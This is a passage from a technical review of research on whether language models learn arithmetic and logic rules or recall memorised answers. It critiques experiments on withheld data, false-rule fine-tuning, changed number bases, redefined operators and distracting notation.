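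After 50 passes through the data, only 8 of 80 two-layer transformers had recovered the hidden entry. For the six triples that no model had recovered, Gray then trained models for 220 passes, and 47 of 60 runs recovered the hidden entry. In a more complex automaton with 8 of 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. No run succeeded without the multi-row training, and average accuracy was 63.1%, about what a constant guess would score.

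This result refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples. It is consistent with the holes in GPT-2, because a wrong hidden entry in the automaton causes errors that training penalises, whereas a model trained with leave-square-out can be wrong about 4+4+1 without making any training errors.

Gray's other experiment uses ordinary next-symbol training. The model receives five numbers, a, b, c, d and u, where

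(a ∘₁ b) ∘₂ c = d

The model has to identify the two hidden operators, write out a ∘₁ b, and apply the second operator to that result and u. The seven operators, mostly logical operations on the binary digits, form 49 ordered pairs. Gray withheld each pair in turn and trained on the other 48, using three seeds per withheld pair.

The transformer averaged 41.8% accuracy on the withheld pairs, while the best interpolation baseline averaged 4.3%. That comparison makes the transformer look better than it is. Two of the other baselines scored 0% on every pair, which suggests that they could not produce an unseen combination. The "Learned Tables" baseline is more informative. It estimates a table for each operator from the training pairs, then tries every combination. The results table compares this baseline with the transformer on five withheld pairs.

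| Withheld pair | Transformer | Best interpolation baseline | Learned Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, then OR | 73.2% | 13.8% | 100% |
| AND, then left shift | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.2% |
| NAND, then OR | 54.4% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Right shift, then XOR | 28.2% | 7.2% | 99.8% |
| OR, then AND | 12.3% | 0.4% | 100% |

The transformers scored 88–94% on the pairs they had trained on, so they could apply the operators reasonably well. Gray argues that some withheld pairs remain open to shortcuts because the training data constrain them too weakly. A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 6 and 7 both become 3. An approximate version of the operator can therefore satisfy many training examples. Similar operators, such as OR and AND, are also hard to tell apart because they give the same output whenever their two input digits match.

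The Learned Tables scores are evidence against part of this explanation, because they show that the training data contained enough information, even for the hardest pairs, for a method designed to look for separate operators. The transformers were not designed to do this, and training penalized them little for an approximation that was good enough for the training pairs. Making them write out the intermediate result helped considerably. Without it, accuracy on "XOR, then OR" fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

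Withholding a region cannot expose a valid simplification, which gives the right answers there too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers on sequences in which each number is, for example, the sum of the previous three, keeping only the remainder after division by 127. The same sequences also satisfy

qₜ = 2qₜ₋₁ − qₜ₋₄

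This shortcut uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but it needs a longer history, so it cannot predict the fourth number. When a shortcut became available this early, the models learned it readily and struggled with the original rule, but they learned the original rule directly when the shortcut became available only much later in the sequence. Scoring each position separately revealed this difference, which an average over the whole sequence would have obscured.

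### Freezing one input of a boolean function

In logic, a withheld region can be half of a truth table. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) examines how networks behave on the withheld part after learning the rest perfectly.

Take two inputs that can each be +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be their product, x₁x₂. During training, x₁ is always +1:

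| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer, x₁x₂ | Answer from x₂ alone | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | training |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | training |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | test |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | test |

A model that copies x₂ is right throughout training and wrong on every test item. Abbe and colleagues predict that networks will tend to learn this solution. Any function of such inputs can be written as a sum of products, and the degree of each product is the number of inputs in it. The predicted solution, which they call the minimum-degree interpolator, fits all the training data while putting as little weight as possible on the products of highest degree. Here it replaces x₁x₂ (degree 2) with x₂ (degree 1).

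They proved that some simplified networks approach this solution. In experiments with 15 inputs, most of them irrelevant to the answer, transformers also came very close to it.

A majority vote among three people shows a less obvious case. Suppose that the first two never both vote −1 in training. The minimum-degree solution is then

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃) / 2

which matches the majority on every training item. When the first two do both vote −1, this becomes 2x₃ − 1, whose sign follows the third voter. It is therefore wrong whenever the third voter chooses +1, which is half of the withheld cases.

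*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) shows that if a model ignores an input that was frozen in training, its error rate on the withheld half is the probability that flipping that input changes the correct answer. An evaluator can therefore calculate this rate in advance. It is 100% for x₁x₂ but only 50% for "A and B" with A always true in training, because when B is false the answer is false either way. Functions like the product so make it easier to tell a model that ignores the input from one that has learned the rule.

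Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, repeated some of these tests. When they withheld only the case in which both inputs of the product are −1, an ordinary transformer got every training case right but scored 0% on the withheld one in all five runs. After they adjusted the network's attention to favour the interactions that the task needs, accuracy on the withheld case rose to 100%. Transformers can therefore compute the rule, and the failure came from a bias that a designer can change. But the designer had to know the rule's structure beforehand, so the adjusted network did not learn it unaided.

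The preference for low degree also has exceptions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer that learned to check whether all its inputs were true, including five that never varied in training. The paper suggests that checking every input is easier for a transformer than ignoring some. Abbe and colleagues reply that this happens when nearly every input matters, and that the usual preference returns once there are enough irrelevant inputs.

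They found another exception in transformers that, like most language models, can attend only to earlier positions. Without a separate encoding of position, one such transformer learned roughly 0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂ for the frozen-input task. With x₁ at −1, this gives −0.1x₂, which has the right sign but is close to zero. Adding position encodings largely restored the preference for low degree. This preference also may not extend from logic to arithmetic. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) reports a transformer that consistently learned a degree-4 function of non-boolean inputs when a linear one would have fitted the data.

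### Many partial heuristics

A model might also combine many rough rules, none of which is the task rule or a memorised sum. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this in four pretrained models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, by examining individual neurons while the models answered short problems such as 226 − 68.

One neuron in Llama3-8B was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Together, rough rules like these can produce an exact answer. For example, if one set of neurons raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180, another does so for answers ending in 8, and a third for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then only 158, the correct answer, is made more likely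 by all three.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of Llama3-8B's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple heuristic, then switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on problems where the heuristic applied, with a smaller drop on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant heuristics lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

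This mechanism could explain why some pretrained models have no clear hole. Training on 20+80 can produce a neuron that responds to sums between 90 and 110, and that neuron can then help with 50+50, which is far from 20+80 on the grid. The mechanism could also explain the diagonal bands of errors in the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, since problems on the same diagonal have the same sum, but nobody has tested that connection directly.

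The evidence that these neurons affect the answers is good, but the evidence for describing them as a "bag of heuristics" is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories and counted a neuron as matching a category if its activity overlapped with it by more than 60%. The models also treated each number up to a certain size as a single symbol, so they had no separate digits to add in columns. The researchers acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

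In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct during addition. By layer 19 of 32, the classifiers could detect almost perfectly whether each column produced a carry, and identify the sum. The individual digits of the answer became clear in later layers. Yan takes this order as evidence that the model computes sums rather than recalling memorised answers, and cites other studies that found separate groups of neurons for each decimal place.

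These findings are easier to reconcile than their labels suggest, because a neuron that is active whenever the units digits add to ten or more is both a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense and a carry signal in Yan's. Yan's classifiers show that the carry information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to produce the answer. A stronger test would alter the carry signal inside the model and check whether the answer changes by exactly ten.

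## Training on a rule that contradicts the real one

Withholding a region cannot remove problems that a model has already seen in pretraining. Rule replacement avoids this by changing the answers, for example by training the model on sums such as 4+6 = 13.

Chen and colleagues published the main study of this method, misleading fine-tuning, in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. They trained small language models on false sums and tested them on short stories that require the same sums. The models usually gave the answers that the false rule implied, although the fine-tuning data contained no stories. Chen and colleagues conclude that models "first abstract, then reason", meaning that they turn a story into a sum and then apply a general rule to it. The experiments are good evidence that the models turn stories into sums, but weaker evidence about how they apply the false rule.

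### Changing the answers instead of the questions

The usual way to prevent a model from recalling answers is to write new questions. But pretraining data is rarely public, and any sensible question might already be in it. Chen and colleagues explain the problem with a simple identity. The probability that a question x and an answer y appear together in real text is

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

Unusual questions have a small p(x), but nobody can be sure how small. Changing the answers makes p(y | x) small even for common questions, because real text nearly always gives the real answer. For example, if a farmer has 4 chickens and buys 6 more, and the new rule makes the answer 13, a model that recalls the stored answer of 10 will be wrong.

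This does not completely rule out contamination, although Chen and colleagues regard it as a guarantee. Their example of a false sum, 4+6 = 12, is correct in base 8, and 4+6 = 13 is correct in base 7, so lessons on number bases may well contain both. A story that ends with 13 chickens is much less likely to exist, so stored answers are not a plausible explanation for high scores on the stories.

### Three kinds of false rule

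**Permuted digits.** One kind of rule gives each digit a new meaning. In the paper's example, each digit from 1 to 8 is written as the next digit up, 9 is written as 1, and 0 stays the same. To solve "42 plus 14", a model has to translate the numbers back to 31 and 93, add them to get 124, and write the result as 235. A story in which a chef divides 35 potatoes among 23 dishes becomes 24 ÷ 12 = 2, which is written as 3.

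**Redefined operators.** Another kind leaves the digits alone and changes the operations. Addition becomes

a ⊕ b = a + b + k

where k is 3, 5 or 7. Subtraction has to change too if it is still to undo addition. The number that leaves others unchanged is now −k, because a + (−k) + k = a. The negative of b is the number that combines with b to give −k, which is −2k − b. Subtracting b means adding this negative, so

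a ⊖ b = a + (−2k − b) + k = a − b − k

With k = 3, 4+6 is 13 and 13−6 is 4. Similarly, multiplication becomes a×b×k and division becomes a÷b÷k, with k equal to 2, 3 or 4. The questions use the ordinary symbols, so nothing in them indicates that the operation has changed.

**Swapped logical symbols.** For logic, Chen and colleagues used FOLIO, a dataset of 1,430 conclusions, each labeled true, false or unknown given a set of premises. FOLIO gives each premise in English and as a formula. They swapped "for all" (∀) with "there exists" (∃), and "and" (∧) with "or" (∨), but kept the original answers. For example, ∀x (Drinks(x) → Dependent(x)), meaning that everyone who drinks is dependent, becomes ∃x (Drinks(x) → Dependent(x)). A model can fit the data by reading ∃ as "for all", because the answer still follows from the original formula.

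### How well the false rules transferred to stories

For the permuted digits and the simple redefined operators, Chen and colleagues trained each model with two passes over 3,600 examples, some written in symbols and others in words, such as "42 plus 14". They generated the test stories from 40 handwritten templates for each operation. They prompted the models to answer directly, because a model that wrote out "4+6 =" first would turn the story into one of its training examples.

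The table gives accuracy under the new rules. The five models date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Permuted digits, sums | Permuted digits, stories | New + and −, sums | New + and −, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.5% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 91.0% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 89.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.1% | 82.1% | 92.0% | 86.5% |
| Phi-3-4B | 89.6% | 80.4% | 88.8% | 80.2% |
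| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 73.1% | 99.3% | 92.1% |

With decimal numbers and permuted digits, the models scored between 77.1% and 96.5% on stories. They also did well with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. With the most restricted form of LoRA, the larger Llama model scored 94.2% on stories and the smaller one scored 88.3%.

The detailed results contain a copying error. For all five models, the column for stories under the new × and ÷ is identical to the column for sums under the new + and −, including the uncertainties. Other parts of the paper report some of the same figures as scores for sums, so the story column is probably the copy and isn't reliable evidence of transfer.

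Some of the other figures also need checking. The larger Llama model scores 99.75% on stories in the detailed results but 98.12% in the comparison with LoRA. The smaller one scores 99.33% with an uncertainty of 2.97 points. If that uncertainty is the standard deviation over the three values of k, it is impossible, because no run can exceed 100%, which limits the standard deviation to about 1.2 points. These problems don't change the main finding, but small differences between the models are unreliable.

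Chen and colleagues report that larger models often transfer the rules better. That holds for the permuted digits, where the story scores broadly rise with model size. But with the new addition and subtraction, the smallest model did better than three larger ones.

### What the models have to recognise in a story

The redefined operators are a better test than the permuted digits. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could handle permuted digits by translating the numbers, doing its usual arithmetic and translating the result back. No test item can rule this out, because the rule is defined as that same translation. With the redefined operators, a model has to add k to the usual answer for stories about buying and subtract k for stories about giving away, so adding k to every answer would not work.

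A model could still choose the right operation almost every time from a few cue words. The printed addition stories all contain "more", the multiplication stories contain "times", and the division stories contain "equally" or "each". An evaluator can break this pattern with a story such as "Sarah has 9 apples, 4 more than Tom. How many does Tom have?" With k = 3, the new subtraction gives 9−4−3 = 2, while a model that treats "more" as a signal to add would answer 9+4+3 = 16.

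Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that models represent the operation itself. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, they examined Llama-3 8B as it answered simple word problems without writing out any steps. Information about the operation became important in layers 13 and 14, the numbers reached the final position in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. They then took the internal activations from a problem about subtracting an unknown y from an unknown x and inserted them while the model was working on 5+3. The answer changed from 8 to 2. Since the subtraction problem contained no numbers, the inserted activations must have carried something like "subtract", which the model applied to 5 and 3.

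*All for One* (2025) identified a small part of Llama-3-8B that was enough to solve bare sums and questions such as "What is the sum of A and B?" On a story about two people's cookies, this part recovered only 0.5% of the model's performance, so the model needs additional components to handle the story. This is a further hint that the model first turns the story into a sum, but the result alone doesn't show what the additional components do.

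### Harder redefinitions

Chen and colleagues also tried four rules that do more than add a constant to a sum or multiply a product by a constant. They redefined one operation at a time, and used 7,200 training examples and only the two Llama models.

| New rule | 8B, sums or products | 8B, stories | 3B, sums or products | 3B, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a+b becomes a²+b | 93.8% | 73.8% | 78.8% | 16.6% |
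| a+b becomes a²+a×b | 90.6% | 72.1% | 32.8% | 13.6% |
| a×b becomes a×b+5 | 99.6% | 89.5% | 94.5% | 65.7% |
| a×b becomes a×b×b | 91.2% | 80.7% | 55.9% | 21.4% |

The larger model did much better on stories, partly because the smaller one never properly learned two of the rules. The first row is the clearest evidence that the models also differ in transfer. The smaller model got 78.8% of the sums right but only 16.6% of the stories, while the larger model's score fell by just 20 points. In a March 2025 preprint, Chen and colleagues suggest from this contrast that reasoning appears through a "phase change" as models grow, but two model sizes are far too few to show one.

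Some of these rules also make the order of the numbers matter. Under a²+b, 4+6 is 22 but 6+4 is 40. A farmer who has 4 chickens and buys 6 ends up with the same number of chickens as one who has 6 and buys 4, so the story doesn't determine which number to square. The scoring assumes a fixed order, so a model that turned the story into 6+4 would get no credit even though it had found the right operation. Counting answers of 40 separately would show how often this happened.

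### A new rule or a correction at the end

For two numbers, the new addition gives the usual sum plus k. A model could therefore apply the new rule each time it adds, or do all the usual arithmetic and add k once at the end. Every item in the main experiment contains a single operation, so both procedures give the same answer on all training and test items, which makes them all agreeing items in the terms of a misleading-pattern dataset.

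A chained sum separates the two. With k = 3, a model that applies the new rule at each step works out 4+6+5 as 4+6+3 = 13, then 13+5+3 = 21. A model that makes one correction at the end gets 15+3 = 18. For n numbers with an ordinary sum of S, the two answers are

S + (n − 1)k and S + k

so longer sums drive them further apart.

| Item, with k = 3 | Ordinary arithmetic | New rule at each step | One correction at the end |
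|---|---|---|---|
| 4+6 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 4+6+5 | 15 | 21 | 18 |
| 4+6+5+2 | 17 | 26 | 20 |
| 4+6−5 | 5 | 5 | 8 or 2 |

The last item is a poor choice because the corrections for addition and subtraction cancel, so the new rule gives the ordinary answer. Changing addition but not multiplication also causes a problem, because the distributive law no longer holds. For example, 2×(1+1) is 10 but 2×1 + 2×1 is 7.

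Chen and colleagues did not run this test, and a wrong answer would need careful interpretation because the training data defines addition only for pairs, and "add everything, then add 3" is a reasonable way to extend it to three numbers. Writing (4+6)+5 makes the two steps explicit, as does a story in which the farmer buys 6 chickens one day and 5 the next.

Testing the steps one at a time also helps. Barman and colleagues recommend scoring the individual operations in a task separately from their combination, and checking whether a procedure remains reliable as the number of repetitions grows. The model should first answer 13 to 4+6 and 21 to 13+5. If it gets both right but answers 18 to (4+6)+5, it probably computed the true total and added 3 once at the end. The evaluator should also test the chained sum before misleading fine-tuning. If the model cannot reach 15 without writing out the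 steps, a later failure to reach 21 is little evidence about whether it learned the new rule. Cheng and colleagues limited their study of the model's internal activity to problems of one or two steps because models often fail even simple multi-step stories when they have to answer immediately.

The harder redefinitions provide some evidence that the model does more than add a constant to the usual result. A model that gets 73.8% of the a²+b stories right must have learned more than that, because the usual sum has to increase by a²−a, which is 12 for 4+6 and 30 for 6+4. But the other three rules each apply just one further operation to the usual result. For example, a²+a×b is the usual sum multiplied by a, and a×b×b is the usual product multiplied by b. A model could therefore score highly on these rules while leaving its ordinary arithmetic unchanged.

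### Evidence that models correct the usual answer

Models do sometimes work this way when they learn a false rule from a prompt. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples of "off-by-one" addition, such as 1+1 = 3 and 2+2 = 5. In Gemma-2 9B, they found six attention heads that together added the extra 1. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model followed the false rule on 86% of items. When the researchers replaced the output of those heads with what the same heads produced on a prompt of ordinary sums, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

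They also added the output of these heads and three weaker ones to a prompt in which the model only had to repeat a number. This pushed the model towards the next number up, so the "+1" was a separate step that the model could apply to any number.

Ye and colleagues found similar evidence in base-8 addition, where no single correction turns every base-10 answer into the right one. If the last digits add up to less than 8, the answer looks the same as in base 10. Otherwise, one or both digits need to change. For example, 25+16 is 43 in base 8, not 41, and 13+35 is 50, not 48. For one of these two kinds of change, Gemma-2 left the base-10 answer as it was 68% of the time and adjusted it correctly only 16% of the time. For the other, the figures were 83% and 14%. It also changed 7% of the answers that needed no change. These errors suggest that the model was adding in base 10 and then adjusting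 the result. Base-8 addition is therefore a useful false rule for an evaluator who wants to make a final correction difficult.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect in much smaller networks. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took networks that could count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned them to count another. In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, q, so a network could count the old letter and add q. They found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" like this around an existing ability, and that removing a few weights or neurons often restored the old behaviour.

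Neither study examined a model after misleading fine-tuning, so they make a final correction plausible but don't show that it occurred. Applying the studies' method to one of Chen and colleagues' models could test this. If disabling a few components restored ordinary answers to both sums and stories, the model must have kept its ordinary arithmetic and added a correction to it. The chained sum would still be needed to show whether the model applies that correction once or at every step.

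### Which layers have to change

Chen and colleagues also froze some of the layers of Phi-3-4B, which has 32, and fine-tuned the rest on the simple redefined operators.

| Layers free to change | Sums | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Last 20 | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| Last 5 | 77.1% | 64.8% |
| First 20 | 95.3% | 84.0% |
| First 15 | 94.8% | 57.4% |
| First 10 | 94.4% | 17.0% |
| First 5 | 90.9% | 7.5% |

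When only the first five layers could change, the model learned the false sums but rarely applied the rule to stories. Chen and colleagues infer that the deeper layers apply rules and combine reasoning steps.

The result fits the stages that Cheng and colleagues found in Llama-3 8B, which also has 32 layers. If a model turns a story into a sum around the middle of the network, a change to the early layers can affect how it reads "4+6" without affecting how it handles the story, while a change after that point affects both. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models.

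The results would be the same if the model only learned to correct its answer at the end. Training only the last five layers still gave 64.8% on stories, and Llama-3 8B does most of the calculation before those layers. A correction there would apply to an answer wherever the sum came from. The experiment also shows only where a model *can* learn the new rule. The story scores are almost identical when only the first 20 or only the last 20 layers are trained, so they don't show which layers matter when all 32 are trained.

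### The logic test lacks its most important control

For logic, Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the original FOLIO problems, then on the formulas with swapped symbols. They used ChatGPT-4o to make the same swaps in English premises, checked the results by hand, and tested the models on them. For example, a premise about all number plates from Istanbul became one about some of them.

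| Model | Original logic | Swapped formulas | Swapped English premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.3% | 67.2% | 62.9% |

Chen and colleagues take the last column as evidence that the models carried the new meanings over from formulas to English. But a model that ignores the changes would get the same credit. In one of their examples, the altered premises are that some plates from Istanbul begin with 34 and that Joe's plate is from Istanbul. The task is to judge whether Joe's plate begins with 34. In ordinary logic the answer is "unknown". A model that has learned to read "some" as "all" answers "true", but so does one that skips over "some" or remembers the original problem, where the premise was about all plates.

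These swaps change the question but not the answer, the reverse of the arithmetic tests, so a model can earn full marks by recalling the original answer. Both models scored about as well as they did on the original problems, which is what we would expect from a model that ignored every swap.

Chen and colleagues report no score for a needed control, a model trained only on ordinary logic and tested on the same altered premises. They show two examples in which such a model correctly answers "unknown". If it scored about 40% overall, the 68.8% score after misleading fine-tuning would be good evidence of transfer, but if it scored 66%, there would be almost no difference to explain.

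A better test would keep the English premises and compute new answers for them. If "all" now means "some", the original premise about Istanbul no longer determines what is on Joe's plate, and the correct answer becomes "unknown". A model that recalls the original answer would be wrong. FOLIO supplies a formula for every premise, so a logic program could compute the new answers.

### False rules in pictures

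Chen and colleagues also tested two models that can read images. They first trained each one to answer ordinary arithmetic problems shown as pictures, then taught it the false operators using text alone.

| Model | Ordinary rules, pictures | False rules, text | False rules, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVa-NeXT-8B | 72.6% | 99.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.0% | 97.1% | 91.5% |

The ordinary picture score shows how well each model can read the problems. Qwen2-VL lost less than five points when the rule changed, so it applied the false rule to nearly every picture it could read, while LLaVa-NeXT lost about 15. The transfer is more impressive because both models had just learned to give ordinary answers to pictures.

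However, the pictures contain written arithmetic problems, so a model only has to read the symbols to recover the sum. The stories are a harder test of abstraction because the model has to work out which operation each one describes.

An evaluator should also check what else the training has changed. After learning a new rule for addition, a model should still give 24 for 4×6. If it gives 27, it has applied the correction too widely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that misleading fine-tuning is disruptive, and they report in the preprint that it did some harm to the model's everyday conversation.

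### Why examples in a prompt scored 0%

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach a false rule without fine-tuning, by putting 12 examples in the prompt and asking the model to refer to them when answering. Both Llama models scored 0% on both sums and stories. This appears to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose models did better on three of four tasks with examples in the prompt than with fine-tuning.

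The two set-ups reward opposite behaviour. Yin and colleagues' examples are all correct under ordinary arithmetic, and the zero factor only saves work, so a model that ignores the pattern and calculates properly gets full marks. The same model gets no marks in Chen and colleagues' test, because every ordinary answer is wrong.

Chen and colleagues caution that a model that ignores the false examples might be failing to pick up the rule, or might be correctly rejecting the claim that 4+6 is 13. They prefer fine-tuning partly because they think it leaves the model no reason to distrust the new rule. They also fine-tuned on 3,600 examples, 300 times as many as they put in the prompt.

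However, the 0% is not a general limit of learning from prompts. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the closely related Llama-3 8B was almost perfect at off-by-one addition of numbers up to 999 after eight examples. None of the examples had the same answer as the test item, so the model could not have copied the answer. More examples helped some models considerably. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2 went from 33% with four examples to 86% with 16.

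Several differences could explain the gap. Ye and colleagues' prompts contained only lines such as 4+3=8, while Chen and colleagues put their examples inside a written request. Ye and colleagues also used a version of Llama-3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The false rules may also have differed in difficulty. Chen and colleagues don't report what the models answered instead. If the models usually answered 10 to 4+6, they were keeping to ordinary arithmetic; otherwise, the prompt or the scoring may have been at fault.

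Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of fine-tuning and in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the documents partly repeated one another and longer prompts caused interference. Most of the information was about made-up things with nonsense names, so the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. For example, the model was told that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and then had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

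Learning from the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning, both for reversing statements like this and for combining two statements to reach a conclusion. But the prompt helped very little when the model had to infer everything else about a category from one fact. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the prompt than with fine-tuning on some tests, including the one that required combining statements.

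One of their experiments is closer to rule replacement. They invented a procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, in which bˣ becomes xᵇ and "sin" becomes "meep". The models had to apply it to combinations of expressions that were not in the examples. With only a few examples, the prompt worked better than fine-tuning. Adding more examples steadily improved fine-tuning but made little difference to the prompt. The scores measured how much of the text matched the correct answer, so they don't show how often the whole answer was right.

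Lampinen and colleagues' results therefore support Yin and colleagues' general claim more than they explain the 0%, because their models had to learn something new, while Chen and colleagues' models had to give up something they already knew. To compare how well the two methods replace existing knowledge, an evaluator could use each to teach one model the same false sums, vary the number of examples, and count answers that follow ordinary addition separately from other errors. Repeating the test with an unfamiliar symbol in place of the plus sign would show how much of the difficulty comes from the conflict with ordinary addition.

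## Testing through the prompt, without training

The simplest way to test a model without training it is to state a new rule in the prompt and have the model apply it. The stated rule is the task rule, and the misleading pattern is the ordinary rule the model learned in pretraining. A stated rule should be easier to pick up than one the model has to infer from examples. Chen and colleagues' models had to infer the rule from examples when they scored 0% on false sums.

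### Addition in another base

Wu, Qiu and colleagues made this design popular in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They compared familiar tasks with versions that changed one assumption, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10, and found that models did considerably worse on the changed versions.

Later studies have reused their prompt. One problem in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) is 66+50 in base 7. These numerals stand for 48 and 35, which add up to 83, or 146 in base 7. A model that ignores the base answers 116. Some of the printed responses reach 146 by converting to base 10 and back, and others by adding the columns directly in base 7. Both methods are valid, so a model that answers 146 has taken account of the base but may not be able to add directly in base 7.

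As with base 8, the answer is the same as in base 10 exactly when no column produces a carry. For example, 32+14 is 46 in bases 7, 9 and 10. For two random n-digit numbers in a base b below 10, the chance of this is

(b − 2)/(2(b − 1)) × ((b + 1)/(2b))ⁿ⁻¹

A model that ignores the base and adds in base 10 would still get about 24% of random two-digit base-9 sums right, and about 4% of five-digit sums. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses base-9 problems, notes that a model can answer some of them correctly without using the changed base. An algebra program can find these problems by solving each one as if it were in base 10 and checking whether the answer is still correct.

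Longer numbers reduce this overlap but make the arithmetic harder. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, became less accurate at ordinary addition as the numbers grew. Misaligned digits and faulty carries explained 87.9%, 62.9% and 92.4% of their errors respectively. A base-9 sum can reveal that a model is adding in base 10 only if it contains a carry, so the control should consist of base-10 sums with the same number of digits and carries. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) matches the number of digits, with 50 addition problems in each base at every length from one to ten digits, but does not appear to match the number of carries.

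*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes the operators instead of the base. It takes word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and gives each problem its own definitions of the four operators, so no single correction works for every problem. Addition might become a+b−2 in one of them. Like chained sums, the multi-step problems also show whether the model applies the new definition at every step. With this definition, 3+4+5 is 8 if the model subtracts 2 at each step, but 10 if it subtracts 2 only at the end.

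### A new order of operations

In *A Versatility Analysis*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Li (2024) changed the order of operations. If addition comes first, and multiplication and subtraction share second place, 8−4×4+9 becomes (8−4)×(4+9), which is 52 instead of the usual 1. Li kept only expressions whose value changes with the order, excluding items such as 2+3×1, which equals 5 either way.

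The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on 200 expressions per condition. Each expression has three operators and two-digit numbers. The columns show how many operators had a new place in the order of operations.

| Prompt | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the order | 95.0% | 58.5% | 39.5% |
| Also asks for step-by-step work | 95.5% | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| Also gives an example with its answer | 97.5% | 58.5% | 36.0% |
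| Also gives an example with full working | 98.5% | 97.5% | 94.0% |

Li counted how often the model kept to the usual order. With two operators moved, it did so on 73 of the 200 expressions, or 60% of its 121 errors. Accuracy therefore fell mostly because the model went back to the familiar rule, although it also made other mistakes.

GPT-4 Turbo could have reached its correct answers in the last row by copying the sequence of steps in the worked example, without using the stated order. In the prompt that Li prints, the worked example is 62×19+57/74 and the test item is 98×43+29/25, so both have the same operators in the same positions. An example with the operators in different positions would rule out this kind of copying.

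These tests also need the usual order as a control. With five-digit numbers, GPT-4 Turbo got only 20.0% of expressions right under the usual order, so its 13.5% with two operators moved is weak evidence of which rule it followed.

Li found a similar conflict in simple logic. GPT-4 Turbo had to combine statements such as "Emily is a cat" and "Cats are afraid of wolves". It correctly answered all 11 questions that depended on mice being afraid of cats, but only 8 of the 17 that depended on cats being afraid of mice. Replacing the names and animals with random strings raised GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy from 90.8% to 95.2% but lowered Llama 2's from 64.4% to 45.6%. Meaningless names remove misleading associations, but they can make a problem harder to follow.

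### Digits that spell out a question

*Semantic Deception* tests how much the ordinary meaning of symbols affects a model's answers. The researchers gave models a table that assigned a word or other symbol to each digit and operator, followed by a sum in the new notation. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4, "the" for 8 and "France" for the plus sign, so the sum 34825+6071= read "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct response is 40896, but a model that follows the ordinary meaning of the words answers "Paris".

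They used the same five addition problems, with three to five digits in each number, at every level of distraction. Each model answered each prompt ten times, giving 50 answers from each model per level. The table shows the share of answers that were correct.

| What the symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Random letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2: Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
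| 3: A statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 4a: A request for a longer answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| 4b: A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

The models date from late 2024 and January 2025. GPT-4o and r1 have identical scores at four of the five levels, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

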